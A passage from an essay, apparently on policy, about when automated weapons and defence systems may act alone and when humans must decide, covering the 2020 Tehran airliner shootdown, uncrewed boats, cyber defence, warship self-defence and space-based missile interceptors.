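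Interception can kill people too. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Under this line, an automatic system with the same false information could have fired, so the rules need another condition. The machine should act alone only when the target's speed, size and path rule out an aircraft with people inside. A person would still have to deal with slow cruise missiles near an airport, and some might get through.

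Drone boats are harder to classify. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives, which are effectively weapons, but an armed patrol boat without a crew may only be conducting surveillance. A reasonable rule would treat an uncrewed boat as an incoming weapon if it came within a set distance of a crewed ship on a collision course and ignored a signal to turn away. When two uncrewed boats meet, both should withdraw, even if one is hit.

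During a cyber attack, rules set in advance could let software block hostile traffic and disconnect machines within its own country's networks, but not disable computers abroad. That restriction might prolong an attack on a power grid, and people could die if hospitals lost electricity. A government could reduce the delay by authorizing a named official to act against foreign computers under strict conditions, much as Eisenhower gave his commanders authority in advance.

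A warship under heavy attack may also need to do more than intercept missiles. If it carries 40 interceptors and fires two at each missile, it can deal with only 20. The captain may have to attack the ship that is launching them. Navies already give captains authority to defend their ships, and this line would leave the decision to attack with the captain. The captain's decision would take longer than an automatic response, and some crews could die because of the delay.

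The hardest case is a defence that destroys long-range missiles shortly after launch. The United States has planned interceptors in space for this purpose, which would have only a few minutes to act and might hit the missile above the country that launched it. At that stage its destination may still be uncertain, and it could be a test or a rocket carrying a satellite. Because the system could not confirm that a weapon was approaching, it should not fire automatically in peacetime. A leader might still want to activate it for a few hours during a crisis. That would be a decision about the resort to force, and the leader would usually have time to ask experts first.
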